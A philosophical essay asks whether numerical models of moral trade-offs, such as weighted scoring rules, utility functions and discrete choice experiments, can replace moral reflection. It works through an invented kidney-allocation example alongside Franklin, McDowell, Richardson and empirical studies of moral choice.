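# Can a model of moral trade-offs replace moral reflection?

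## Models of moral trade-offs and moral reflection

A moral trade-off is a choice in which gaining in one moral value means losing in another. Psychologists who study moral dilemmas usually mean any choice of this kind, but in *Moral Dilemmas*, their survey of that research, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane point out that this definition includes some very easy choices. For example, someone on the way to meet a friend for coffee sees a child collapse in the street. Stopping to help means breaking a promise, but nobody needs to think about it for long. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane reserve the word "dilemma" for choices where every option has a strong moral reason against it and where it is appropriate to feel torn, such as a hospital director's choice between two sick boys who both need the only available liver.

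People who face many trade-offs often write down a rule, or model, for settling them. They list what counts, decide how much each item counts, and combine the items to get an answer. On the substitution view, a good enough model can replace moral reflection in one case, in a class of cases, or altogether. On the tool view, a model can help moral reflection, but the model's authority comes from reflection outside it.

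### The parts of a model

A model of a moral trade-off is an explicit rule for ranking options or choosing among them based on their considerations, the features that count morally for or against each option. Many models give each consideration a numerical weight, which is how much one unit of it counts relative to the others. The simplest way to combine weighted considerations is the additive rule, which multiplies the amount of each consideration by its weight and sums the results.

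In an invented case, a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Patient A would gain 15 years of life from the transplant, has waited 2 years and has no dependants. Patient B would gain 10 years, has waited 5 and has 2 dependants. The hospital weights each year of life gained at 1, each year of waiting at 1 and each dependant at 1.5.

| Consideration | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
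|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Years waited | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Dependants | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Score | | 17 | 18 |

Patient B gets the kidney by a single point. To see what that point rests on, subtract A's score from B's and leave the weights as unknowns:

score(B) − score(A) = 3 × (weight on waiting) + 2 × (weight on dependants) − 5 × (weight on years of life)

With the hospital's weights this comes to 3 + 3 − 5 = 1. If the weight on dependants falls to 1, the patients tie, and if it falls any further, the kidney goes to A. The choice also flips if the weight on waiting falls below two thirds, or if the weight on years of life rises above 1.2. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since multiplying all three by ten would multiply both scores by ten and leave their order unchanged. So the figure of 1.5 is a moral claim that one dependant counts for as much as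 a year and a half of a patient's life. Some people will find that claim offensive even though they accept the arithmetic.

### From Franklin's letter to utility theory

In 1772 the chemist and minister Joseph Priestley asked Benjamin Franklin for advice on whether to accept a post with Lord Shelburne. Franklin answered that he knew too little of the circumstances to say what Priestley should decide, but that he could tell him how. Priestley should divide a sheet of paper into two columns, one for reasons in favour and one for reasons against, and write down each reason as it came to mind over three or four days. He should then estimate the weights of the reasons and strike out those that balanced, either two opposed reasons that seemed equal or one reason and two opposed reasons that together matched it. Once he saw where the balance lay, he should wait another day or two in case something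 new turned up, and then decide. Franklin called the method "moral or prudential algebra".

In the kidney case, Franklin's method would cancel B's three extra years of waiting against three of A's five extra years of life. That leaves two years of life for A and two dependants for B, so B gets the kidney if the dependants weigh more. This is the additive rule worked out by hand. Franklin told Priestley that nobody can weigh reasons with the precision of algebra, but that having them all in view at once made him less likely to take a rash step. The person using the method decides how much each reason weighs, and waits some days before deciding so that he can change the list.

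Two centuries later Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave this kind of weighing a full formal treatment. Their book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the classic statement of multi-attribute utility theory, the part of decision analysis that deals with choices serving several aims. The decision-maker names the aims and picks something measurable, an attribute, to stand for each. By asking her to compare outcomes and gambles, the analyst then draws up a scale *u* for each attribute, running from 0 for the worst level in play to 1 for the best. Further questions, about how much of one attribute she would give up for more of another, fix the weights *k*. In the simplest case an option *x* receives the utility

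U(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

Keeney and Raiffa also set out the conditions under which a plain sum is valid, and gave other formulas for when those conditions fail. The scales need not be linear. In the kidney rule, the fifteenth extra year of life counts as much as the first, but in a multi-attribute model later years could count for less.

For the substitution view, the most important difference between a utility function and Franklin's sheet of paper is that the function can be reused, which has little to do with its mathematics. Priestley has no further use for the sheet once he has made up his mind. A utility function can still be applied after the interview that produced it, by a clerk who has never met the decision-maker, to options that nobody had thought of at the time. It makes sense to ask whether a model could replace her only if it can be reused in this way.

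### Moral reflection

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), Henry Richardson describes reasoning as active or explicit thinking in which a person, responsibly guided by her assessment of her reasons, tries to reach a well-supported answer to a well-defined question. Moral reasoning, on his account, is mainly such reasoning about what one morally ought to do. A person who reasons responsibly is answerable to standards for thinking a question through well, though these standards permit more than one route to a conclusion.

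One of Richardson's running examples comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student in occupied Paris cannot decide whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or leave for England and join the Free French. By the time he asks Sartre for advice, he has a fairly definite question with two options, so he must already have thought about what he could do and what mattered in his situation. Moral reflection includes that earlier thinking. It is explicit thinking about what one ought to do, or what matters, in which one can question and change one's starting points. The student might come to doubt that patriotism is a duty at all. Richardson allows for this kind of change. He holds that our moral knowledge is very imperfect and that, if we can learn morally, we probably should revise which considerations we recognise, often by reinterpreting a principle we began with.

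Someone who reflects on who should get the kidney may conclude that the weight on dependants should be 0.8 instead of 1.5. She may also decide that dependants should not count, that a long wait gives a patient a claim nobody should trade against years of life, or that the hospital should toss a coin. The additive rule can accommodate a new weight, but nothing in it leads to the other conclusions.

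Richardson grants that explicit reasoning is sometimes a bad idea, as in an emergency, when a person should simply act. But he holds that if a situation does call for thinking, people should do it responsibly. Whether a rule that spares people some reflection is objectionable therefore depends on which reflection it spares them.

### What a model might replace

At a minimum, a model might replace a person's own verdict in a single case. For example, a surgeon might use a model to score two patients, A and B, from their files, then give a kidney to B based on the scores without weighing the patients herself. She can still use her own judgement in later cases.

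Suppose instead that the hospital adopts the rule for every kidney. The model now replaces the verdicts in a class of cases, and there is a respectable argument for allowing this. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose work Richardson discusses, observed that people can have good reason not to act on their own weighing of reasons. In his example, Ann faces an important investment decision after a long, stressful day and has reason not to rely on her best assessment of it. Raz calls this an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. It is justified because someone with Ann's limitations will probably do more of what the reasons support if she doesn't act on some of them directly. A hospital whose surgeons are tired, or fond of particular patients, could make the same argument.

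Even so, somebody has to notice when a case falls outside the range in which the rule works. Richardson makes a similar point about utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill, who held that people should mostly follow secondary principles drawn from experience instead of calculating afresh. The main thing a person who lives by such principles still has to recognise is when they are misleading in a particular case. A points system does not identify these cases, though they may be rare.

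The most ambitious proposal is that a model should set the values themselves, including what goes on the list and how much each item counts. The kidney rule cannot do this, because it takes the list and the weights as inputs. A second model might supply them, for instance by averaging the answers to a public survey. But someone must first choose to let the public decide, choose whom to ask and choose to average the answers, and each of those choices is open to moral objection. A defender of full substitution needs a model that requires no such choices, or an argument that they are not moral choices.

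### The argument for the tool view

The main argument for the tool view is short.

1. People build models of moral trade-offs from moral convictions they already hold.
2. People reject a model when its implications fail on reflection.
3. So whatever authority a model has depends on reflection outside it.

The premises resemble what Richardson writes about moral theories. He doubts that applying the correct moral theory could replace moral reasoning. Theories develop against a broad background of moral convictions and gain support by accounting for them. We can also reject a theory because its concrete implications do not sit well with us on due reflection. Richardson adds that a theory faithful to the complexity of moral life will contain conflicts among its own elements, and that priority rules are unlikely to cover every contingency. He is discussing whole theories, but his doubts apply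 at least as much to a points system for allocating kidneys.

Patient C would gain one year of life, has waited one year and has eleven dependants. Under the kidney rule, C scores 1 + 1 + 16.5 = 18.5 and gets the kidney ahead of both A and B. Many people who had no complaint about the weights will now want to cap the points for dependants. They cannot justify the cap by the rule, since the rule put C first.

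The argument's conclusion does not clearly follow from its premises. Even if people built an instrument from their own judgements, they need not check it against those judgements forever. People could tell hot from cold by touch long before there were thermometers, and they would have rejected a thermometer that ranked ice above boiling water. Today everyone trusts the thermometer over the hand. A defender of replacing moral reflection with a model can therefore accept both premises as history and argue that some models no longer need checking.

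The reply has to be that the two cases differ, and I think they do in one respect: — 

a thermometer has a theory of heat and other kinds of thermometer behind it, so we can check it without going back to the hand. It is hard to name anything comparable for the kidney rule. Another points system would agree or disagree with it, but the second system would come out of moral convictions too. John Rawls, whom Richardson quotes, called moral philosophy "Socratic" for a related reason: its subject is conduct that self-examination shapes.

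The conclusion is also narrower than it may seem. A surgeon who follows the rule tonight need not reflect tonight, just as someone can multiply without proving the multiplication table. The necessary reflection may have taken place when the hospital adopted the rule. The argument is therefore compatible with replacing single verdicts, and with replacing the verdicts in a class of cases as long as somebody watches for patients like C. It is strongest against the proposal that a model should set the values.

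### The argument for the substitution view

The case for replacing moral reflection with a model starts from how badly people weigh moral considerations. People often cannot give reasons for their moral intuitions, a state the psychologist Jonathan Haidt called dumbfounding. Their judgements about hypothetical cases also shift with arbitrary details, such as the order in which the cases are presented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found such lapses in professional philosophers too, despite their training. A model avoids order effects because it gives patient A a score of 17 and patient B a score of 18 regardless of which file comes first.

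This is partly an argument about fairness. If the order of the files can determine who gets the kidney, one patient loses out for a reason nobody would defend. Reflection that varies in this way also seems a poor source of authority, so the tool view's own argument counts against that view.

People may be less erratic than the argument assumes. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* reports that people's judgements about dilemmas passed a demanding consistency test from economics, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preferences, which roughly rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The two findings are compatible, since a person's answers can be consistent within one sitting and still depend on how the experimenter arranged the questions.

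A larger problem is that a consistent rule can still be wrong. If the weight on dependants changed from 1.5 to minus 1.5, the rule would be just as consistent, but it would penalise patients for having children. The substitution view needs the further premise that the model's weights are at least as good as the ones people apply when they think case by case. That may well be true in some fields, and simple formulas have outperformed experts at a number of prediction tasks, but consistency alone cannot support the premise.

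### Trade-offs without arithmetic

Both arguments assume that a model can include moral considerations. Someone could doubt this and still believe that morality is largely a matter of trade-offs. On this view, human values are many and hard to grasp, and much of moral life consists of managing conflicts among them, such as those between enjoying life now and becoming a better person, between the interests of the many and those of the few, and between principles and consequences. People go wrong when they judge a whole question, like immigration, by a single value, such as security or equality.

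Economists and engineers handle trade-offs with mathematics that needs well-defined quantities. Nobody can yet define human values reliably, let alone quantify them, so the usual mathematical tools aren't suited to them. Thought experiments are useful because an extreme choice makes it easier to see the principle by which someone balances one value against another. That principle matters more than the answer to the particular puzzle.

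The conclusion goes too far if it means that numbers are useless. Anyone who gives the kidney to B has accepted that, in this case, three more years of waiting and two dependants together outweigh five years of life, whether or not she can define fairness or need. Seeing that written down might change her mind. But the position is right that even if morality is about trade-offs, it doesn't follow that a model can make them. The more of our values we have yet to identify, the more likely the model is to leave something out, and adjusting the weights can't correct for a missing value.

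### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium, named by Rawls, is moral philosophers' standard account of how people can correct their judgements without handing them over to a formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. It starts from considered judgements, which are moral judgements that a person holds with confidence, knowing the relevant facts, in conditions that favour clear thought, such as when she is not frightened or upset and does not stand to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that explain those judgements and extend them to new cases. Where a principle and a judgement clash, she may revise either. Someone who likes the kidney rule but recoils at patient C can cap the points for dependants, or she can decide that her reaction to C was a prejudice against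 large families and keep the rule as it is. In the narrow version of the method, she only tidies up the judgements she began with. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from philosophy and the sciences, and even her firmest convictions remain open to revision. She reaches equilibrium when her principles and considered judgements fit together, though no one could complete the method in its pure form. Some philosophers have built formal models of the process, but in the process itself an elegant principle has no influence until the person reflecting agrees with it.

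## Choosing which considerations go into the model

Someone chose the three considerations in the hospital's kidney rule. Before anyone can argue about weights, someone has to decide what the options are, which of their features count, and how to describe and measure each feature, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal a mistake in those decisions.

The rule compares patients A and B for a single kidney. If A has a sister who would donate one of hers, A could have the sister's kidney and B the hospital's, and nobody would need to rank the patients. A formula for scoring patients cannot produce this option, so someone has to think of asking A's family.

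### What the columns decide

The next choice is which features to include and what to call them. A small change to either can change which of the two patients gets the kidney, even if the hospital keeps the same weights.

| Version of the rule | Patient A | Patient B | Kidney goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 17 | 18 | B |
| Dependants left out | 17 | 15 | A |
| Dependants counted as yes or no | 17 | 16.5 | A |
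| B's extra years each counted as 0.8 | 17 | 16 | A |
| Both patients' extra years counted as 0.8 | 14 | 16 | B |

Leaving dependants out of the model has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero, but the omission is harder for a colleague to notice and object to.

The last two rows adjust years of life for quality. Health economists often do this by multiplying each year by a number, such as 1 for full health or 0 for a state as bad as death. Suppose that five years of dialysis have left B with bone disease, so that each year B gains counts as 0.8. B then loses by a point, and would lose at any figure below 0.9. B's long wait now adds points in one column and reduces them in another. Anyone with a lasting disability would lose points in the same way, which many people think unjust. A committee could adopt this adjustment without noticing that it had made a moral decision, because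 "years of life, adjusted for quality" sounds like a more accurate measurement of the same thing.

### Recognising what counts

Medieval Catholic casuists, who reasoned about morality case by case, had a set of questions for describing an action: who did it, to whom, where, when, why, how and by what means. Full answers would cover every feature of the action, but they wouldn't show which features are morally relevant. In his article for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richardson treats picking out the relevant features as a skill. He writes that recognising a moral issue takes highly trained capacities and a broad range of emotional responses. Sartre's student saw that his mother and the Free French mattered, and he didn't give that importance to wearing a uniform or eating French cheese, though his choice would have affected both.

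Philosophers disagree about the source of this skill. Some in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries stressed inborn sympathy, while those who follow Aristotle put more weight on training perception and emotions together. Aristotle thought cowards overestimate dangers and rash people underestimate them. If he was right, someone with badly trained feelings could draw up a bad list of considerations in good faith.

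A description can be accurate and still omit something that matters. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. *Accounting for Context* (2026) raises the possibility that the five are escaped murderers and the one is a scientist close to a major medical discovery. The original description would still be accurate, but some readers will think the new facts change the answer. Others will think such facts shouldn't count at all, and more information about the people won't settle that disagreement.

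Trying to avoid these problems by starting from a few very general considerations leaves more decisions to whoever applies them. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan, 2024) sets out a list of this kind by the philosopher W. D. Ross, with six headings: duties arising from one's own past acts, duties arising from the acts of others, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not harming people. Perhaps the list omits nothing important, but the hospital can't measure justice directly. It has to decide whether a long wait gives a patient a claim of justice, and whether points for dependants are a kindness to children or an injustice to people without dependants.

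### McDowell's argument against a complete code

John McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argued that nobody could write this skill down as a set of rules. On his account, a kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and what she notices is her whole reason for acting. Sensitivity to feelings isn't enough, because she must also be able to tell when the important fact is that one person has a right, even though respecting it will upset somebody else. Since any mixture of moral demands can turn up in one situation, McDowell concludes that the virtues are a single ability to recognise what situations require.

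McDowell finds it implausible that someone with a reasonably adult moral outlook exercises this ability by combining a principle she knows with a fact about the case and deducing what to do. He agrees with Aristotle that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. If she wrote her outlook down as a code, however subtle, she would meet cases in which applying it mechanically struck her as wrong. This need not mean she had changed her mind, since the code may never have captured what she thought.

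*Can Machines Act Ethically?* (Ball, Helliwell and Rossi, 2025) explains a worry about the idea that a kind person acts without a rule. Acting rationally involves acting consistently towards some end, and it's hard to see how anyone could do that without following something like a rule. If the kind person has no rule, perhaps she is just reacting to each case as it comes.

McDowell replies with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A man told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008, believing that he is going on as before. Nothing he wrote or said up to 1000 ruled this out, so his earlier answers can't be explained by a mental mechanism that guaranteed the later ones. On McDowell's account, people continue the series in the same way because they share a sense of what is similar to what, in arithmetic as much as in morals. A moral judgement can therefore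 be consistent with earlier ones even if nobody can state a formula that covers them all.

McDowell illustrates the choice between considerations with someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Several facts about her evening could have moved her to act, and she acted on her friend's trouble because it stood out to her as the reason to act. McDowell calls such a fact salient. He denies that she could have ranked her concerns in advance for every situation life might bring. A points system for patients has to list its considerations before the patients arrive, so his view counts directly against the idea that such a system could be complete.

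The example from arithmetic allows for consistency without a formula, but it doesn't show that morality has no formula, since adding 2 has one. To support the claim that a moral outlook in particular resists codification, McDowell mostly appeals to its plausibility and to the exceptions that people keep finding. Furlan's version of the claim is that nobody can finitely or reasonably spell out the exceptions to moral principles. Being unable to list them finitely is different from being unable to list them reasonably, because a list might be finite and still be far too long for any hospital to write.

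McDowell accepts that a person's sense of a case can be wrong. He thinks it is very hard to see clearly what morality requires, partly because selfish fantasy distorts people's view, and he recommends humility. People can also argue about what is salient. A well-chosen description may bring someone to see a case differently, although it can't compel agreement as a proof would.

### How twenty people chose

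In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) studied how people choose considerations for allocating kidneys. Between January and July 2024, they held online interviews with 20 people in the United States recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each participant imagined joining a hospital committee designing new allocation rules. The interviewer asked which features of a patient should and shouldn't count, then asked about others the participant hadn't mentioned.

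Participants then compared three pairs of patients, thinking aloud as they chose. The patients in the first pair differed in two features that the participant had called relevant, one favouring each patient. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and gave six facts about each patient: years of life gained, dependants, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and serious past crimes. The researchers took these pairs from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers when they saw the same pair again. Two members of the team coded the transcripts independently, and the whole team then identified the main themes.

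Almost all participants brought up age unprompted, and almost all ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation. They disagreed about dependants. Many thought dependants should count, but some of them cared only whether a patient had any, and two gave priority to patients whose dependants were young. Others thought dependants were medically irrelevant, or that counting them was unfair to people without children. One participant said that a child's loss of a parent was enormous and did not want to weigh one child's loss against two children's. A hospital that followed this view would consider only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, and patient A would get the kidney.

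People who agreed that a feature mattered sometimes disagreed about why. Some took a long time on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, others took it as a sign of years of suffering, and others thought it fair to favor those who had waited longest. The interviewers had explained that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, and several participants thought the wait mattered only once it reached that range, so they would count B's five years but not A's two.

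Participants also set aside features they had accepted as relevant. One ignored a difference of two years on the waiting list because the difference in life expectancy was five years. Another chose a patient who had a dependant and would gain 10 years of life over a patient who had no dependants and would gain 20. This participant imagined that 10 more years would let the first patient see a child become a young adult. Separate columns for years of life and dependants would not capture this reason, which depends on how long a child takes to grow up.

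Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, but while comparing two patients found that working hours seemed to indicate quality of life after the transplant. The participant might have changed their mind, or might have cared about quality of life all along and only then seen that it made working hours relevant. McDowell allows that no sharp line separates the two. Six participants expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some wanted to know more about the patients before deciding.

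Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models, which use the additive rule, fit this reasoning badly. A linear model gives a feature the same weight whatever the other features are, but participants' weights depended on the other features. It also counts every extra unit equally, whereas half of the participants used thresholds or some other uneven scale. Some linear models use only the differences between two patients, so they can't represent whether a patient has waited more than five years. Models built from if-then rules can handle thresholds, but the researchers think such models might need too many rules to manage, and different rules for each person. The researchers suggest combining rules with weights, and learning about people's values through discussion as well as surveys.

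Some of these faults are easy to repair. If the hospital replaces "number of dependants" with "has a dependant under 18", it can keep adding up points as before. The interviews are stronger evidence against fixing one set of considerations for everybody and then asking people only how much weight to give each. But only twenty Americans took part, making three comparisons each, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have had reasons they didn't mention. A model also shouldn't necessarily copy everything the participants did. Ignoring a two-year difference in waiting time may express a view about fairness, or it may just make a hard choice easier.

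### Approximation and repair

A defender of the substitution view could accept nearly all of this. The kidney rule only has to give good answers about most kidneys, even if it doesn't capture everything that anyone might see in a case, and when it fails the hospital can add another consideration. McDowell's own view that moral generalisations hold for the most part is compatible with such a rule, and a transplant unit faces a much narrower range of cases than a person does over a whole life.

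Counting dependants as yes or no, instead of by number, cuts the score of Patient C, who has eleven, from 18.5 to 3.5, so C no longer comes first. The same repair also gives the kidney to A instead of B. Whoever makes the repair has to decide whether that second change is an improvement or a new mistake, and can't determine this from either score.

Something had obviously gone wrong with C, but many omissions are harder to spot. If the form has no space for a relative who is willing to donate, A's score is the same whether or not A has one. The hospital will learn of the omission only if somebody considers A's situation without relying on the form. Repairs can make such omissions rarer, perhaps rare enough for the hospital to use the rule every day, but someone still needs to check for them.

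*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) treats the scope of moral attention as a problem of limited resources. In its framework, moral breadth is the range of beings that someone treats as morally relevant, and moral depth is the amount of inference needed to evaluate how they affect one another. A reasoner with limited resources has to give up some of one to get more of the other. This is a good explanation of why every person and every machine must leave something out, but it doesn't determine which considerations a model of moral trade-offs should include. A hospital that can consider only five features still has to decide which five, and that limit doesn't settle whether a patient's children matter more than the patient's years in the queue.

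A computer could instead learn from past decisions, without anyone writing down a list. McDowell's argument doesn't rule this out, because he is arguing against the formula, and he thinks people learn moral concepts from a few examples and some discussion of them. He adds that this kind of learning depends on a common human nature and shared forms of life. Experiments could partly settle whether an AI system can learn without that background. Even so, a system that learns from hospital files can't learn from facts that nobody recorded, and someone must judge which past decisions were good ones to learn from.

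### Judgement that people cannot put into words

Jan Kulveit's *Limits to Legibility* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that explicit reflection can supply whatever a model of moral trade-offs leaves out. His main example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One part searches through possible moves in steps a person can follow. The other part is a neural network, trained on a huge number of games, that estimates how promising a position is. Nobody can easily trace its estimates back to particular games. Kulveit thinks human reasoning has the same two parts, and that expertise often lies mostly in the second.

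Asking people to justify such judgements can make the judgements worse. In one of Kulveit's examples, someone senses that a system for organising tasks would not suit a particular person. When pressed for a reason, the speaker cites some research seen on Twitter. The questioner points out that the research is weak, and the speaker gives up the judgement, even though it came from experience with perhaps a hundred people and not from the research. Kulveit advises saying openly that the judgement comes from experience, and how often similar feelings have proved right.

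Most of *Limits to Legibility* is about reasoning in general, but a later note in the essay extends its point to values. According to the note, intuitive judgement can represent values such as caring, and attempts to replace it with verbal moral reasoning are perhaps the most common cause of mistakes in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do good. If explicit reasoning can't capture everything people value, a list of considerations drawn up after long reflection will be incomplete too. This is awkward for the tool view, on which a model's authority comes from reflection, because the person reflecting may be relying on a sense of the case that she can only partly describe.

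Kulveit offers an analogy with AlphaGo and his own experience, but the analogy is weakest for moral judgments. Every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so AlphaGo's training could correct its estimates. A surgeon may find out whether a transplant worked, but she can't learn from the outcome whether the right patient received it. The prejudices of people around her may also have shaped her feelings, and in new situations she may have no relevant experience. Richardson gives the example of whether society should enforce contracts for surrogate motherhood. People's moral perceptions are unreliable here, so they have to reason explicitly about whether such a contract is more like paying a babysitter or paying a prostitute.

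Tacit judgement can still help identify considerations that neither the model nor an argument would reveal alone. Suppose a surgeon feels uneasy that B has the higher score. Her unease may come from years of treating similar patients, or from her reaction to B's weight or accent. She can ask herself whether she would feel the same about a thinner patient, and recall what happened to the patients B reminds her of. If she identifies a feature that should count, the hospital can add it to the form and apply it to everyone. If she can't name one, her unease is still a reason to examine B again while there is time, though hardly a reason to give the kidney to A.

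## Measuring how much each consideration counts

Once the hospital has settled its list, it needs a number for each item. In the invented case, the hospital declared that a dependant counts for 1.5. A real committee would have to get that figure from people, either by asking them directly or by working it out from the choices they make between patients.

### Asking people for weights

Swing weighting is a common way to ask people how much each consideration counts. Suppose the patients on the hospital's list would gain between 0 and 20 years of life, have waited between 0 and 10 years and have between 0 and 4 dependants. A surgeon imagines a patient at the bottom of all three ranges and considers which single change, from the bottom of a range to the top, would most strengthen that patient's claim to the kidney. *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute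 Relative Importance* explains that people first rank these changes, or swings, and then score them, with the top one usually getting 100 points automatically. This surgeon gives 100 points to years of life, 50 to waiting and 30 to dependants.

| Consideration | Range | Points for the whole swing | Points per unit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 0 to 20 | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Years waited | 0 to 10 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
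| Dependants | 0 to 4 | 30 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

The surgeon's answers reproduce the hospital's weights, but what her points mean depends on the ranges. If patient C joins the list, the range for dependants runs from 0 to 11, and she would have to raise her 30 points to 82.5 to give each dependant the same weight as before. If she treats the 30 as "how important dependants are" and leaves it unchanged, the weight per dependant drops to about 0.55 and the kidney goes to A instead of B, even though nothing about A or B has changed.

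A hospital would also have to combine several surgeons' answers. *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, which compares the methods using diabetic patients' views on glucose monitors, converts each person's points into shares of that person's total and averages the shares. If half the surgeons gave dependants 30% of their points and the other half gave them 0%, the average would be 15%, which none of them accepts.

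### Inferring weights from choices

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in several features, and a researcher estimates the weights that best explain their choices. *Strengthening the evidence-base of integrated care for people with multi-morbidity in Europe* describes a project that used both this method and swing weighting. Choice experiments have a strong theoretical basis, but they can cover only a few criteria because they take so much effort from participants. The project therefore used swing weighting for its full list of criteria.

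The models behind these experiments assume that a person gives each option a score, that random influences push the score up or down each time she considers it, and that she picks whichever option comes out higher. With a standard assumption about the random part, the chance that she chooses B over A follows the logit formula, where *e* is about 2.718:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(B) − score(A)))

Patient B scores 18 and patient A scores 17. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. A tie would give 50%, and a lead of five points would give more than 99%.

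A researcher runs the calculation backwards. If a surgeon chooses B 73 times in 100, the odds are 73 to 27, and the natural logarithm of those odds is about 1. So B leads by one point:

3 × (weight on waiting) + 2 × (weight on dependants) − 5 × (weight on years of life) = 1

Many sets of weights satisfy that equation, so the researcher needs choices between other patients too. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people 60 pairs of kidney patients in a session and fitted weights to each person's answers. A hospital could use such weights to score new patients, and some companies already sell choice models as advice to professionals.

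The score in the formula is usually the additive sum, so the method has any defects that the additive rule has. Smeele, Chorus and colleagues reviewed 277 studies in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics* (2023) and concluded that the usual models leave out moral costs and benefits. For example, someone might treat a patient out of respect for the patient's right to care, even though treating someone else would do more good overall.

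### Noise and indecision

Multiplying all the hospital's weights by ten leaves its ranking of patients unchanged. In the logit formula, however, it turns B's lead of one point into a lead of ten, and the predicted share of choices for B rises from 73% to almost 100%. The size of the fitted weights therefore depends on how regularly a person chooses, as well as on what she values. The formula can show this with a number *s* for the amount of randomness:

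P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(B) − score(A))/s)

Doubling *s* and every weight leaves the predictions unchanged, so researchers can infer each weight from choices only as a multiple of *s*. By convention, they set *s* to 1.

This is why the formula cannot separate noise from indecision or disagreement. One surgeon may be sure that B should get the kidney but misread the files and choose A 27 times in 100. Another may read every file carefully, find the two claims almost equal and also choose A 27 times. Or a hundred surgeons may choose once each, all of them sure, with 73 for B and 27 for A. All three cases give 73% for B, but the careless surgeon needs a clearer form, the undecided one might reasonably toss a coin, and the hundred surgeons have a disagreement to discuss.

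The formula can also make the same prediction for an easy choice as for a hard one. Suppose A had a twin who was identical except that the twin would gain 16 years instead of 15. The twin leads A by one point, just as B does, so the formula again predicts 73%. But almost anyone who thinks years of life matter would pick the twin every time, because A has no advantage over the twin.

Researchers can reduce the problem by letting people answer that they cannot decide. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares AI models' answers with people's on dilemmas about who should get a kidney. Extra training on human answers made the models express indecision more often, but they still misjudged when it was appropriate. The paper suggests training models to match the spread of human choices instead of predicting a single answer. That would help a model reproduce the 73%, but it would not explain why people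 split that way.

### The war dilemma

Fitting one set of weights to a person makes sense only if her choices could come from a single ranking. Guzmán, Barbato, Sznycer and Cosmides (2022) tested this in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* with a dilemma about war. Country A is certain to defeat country B, whose rulers started the war though its civilians opposed it. Bombing civilians would make B surrender sooner and save conscripted soldiers on both sides. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die if A bombs nobody, and almost none will die if it kills 4 million civilians. Unlike most trolley problems, the dilemma also allows answers in between, such as killing 2 million civilians and losing 3 million soldiers.

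The researchers recruited 1,745 adults in the United States through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant answered 21 scenarios with different numbers of lives at stake, then answered them again with one detail changed: either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Some participants saw the two versions in the opposite order. The researchers asked participants for what they felt was morally right, which might differ from what they thought was right. Most participants (71%) chose a compromise at least once, sparing some civilians and saving some soldiers.

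To check whether the answers were consistent, the researchers used the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. The axiom treats every choice as evidence of a ranking. If someone picks outcome *x* when *y* was available, she ranks *x* at least as high as *y*. If a chain of such choices leads from *x* down to *z*, no other choice may show that she ranks *z* strictly above *x*. Two of the actual scenarios show how a person could break this rule, with all figures in millions:

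| Options (civilians spared, soldiers saved) | Her choice |
|---|---|
| (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) | (1, 3) |

If she thinks it better to save more lives when nobody else loses by it, no single ranking fits both of her choices. She chooses (0, 6) over (1, 4), which saves more soldiers than (1, 3), so she must rank (0, 6) above (1, 3). But she also chooses (1, 3) over (0, 7), which saves more soldiers than (0, 6), so she must rank (1, 3) above (0, 6).

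A participant could commit as many as 152 violations over the 21 scenarios, and simulated people who answered at random typically committed 61. Between 71% and 78% of the real participants committed none, depending on the version of the story. Even among those who made compromises, about 60% committed none and about 90% committed seven or fewer. Economists have proved that when choices pass this test, some well-behaved scoring function reproduces all of them. So for most participants, a model could have matched their answers to this dilemma in this sitting.

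Guzmán and colleagues argue that deliberate reasoning can't explain the results. The scenarios contained 29 outcomes, so a participant who tried to stay consistent by reasoning would have had to keep track of up to 435 comparisons and check each new answer against them. The researchers conclude that an unconscious process, which they call the moral trade-off system, weighs the values and produces a feeling that one outcome is most right.

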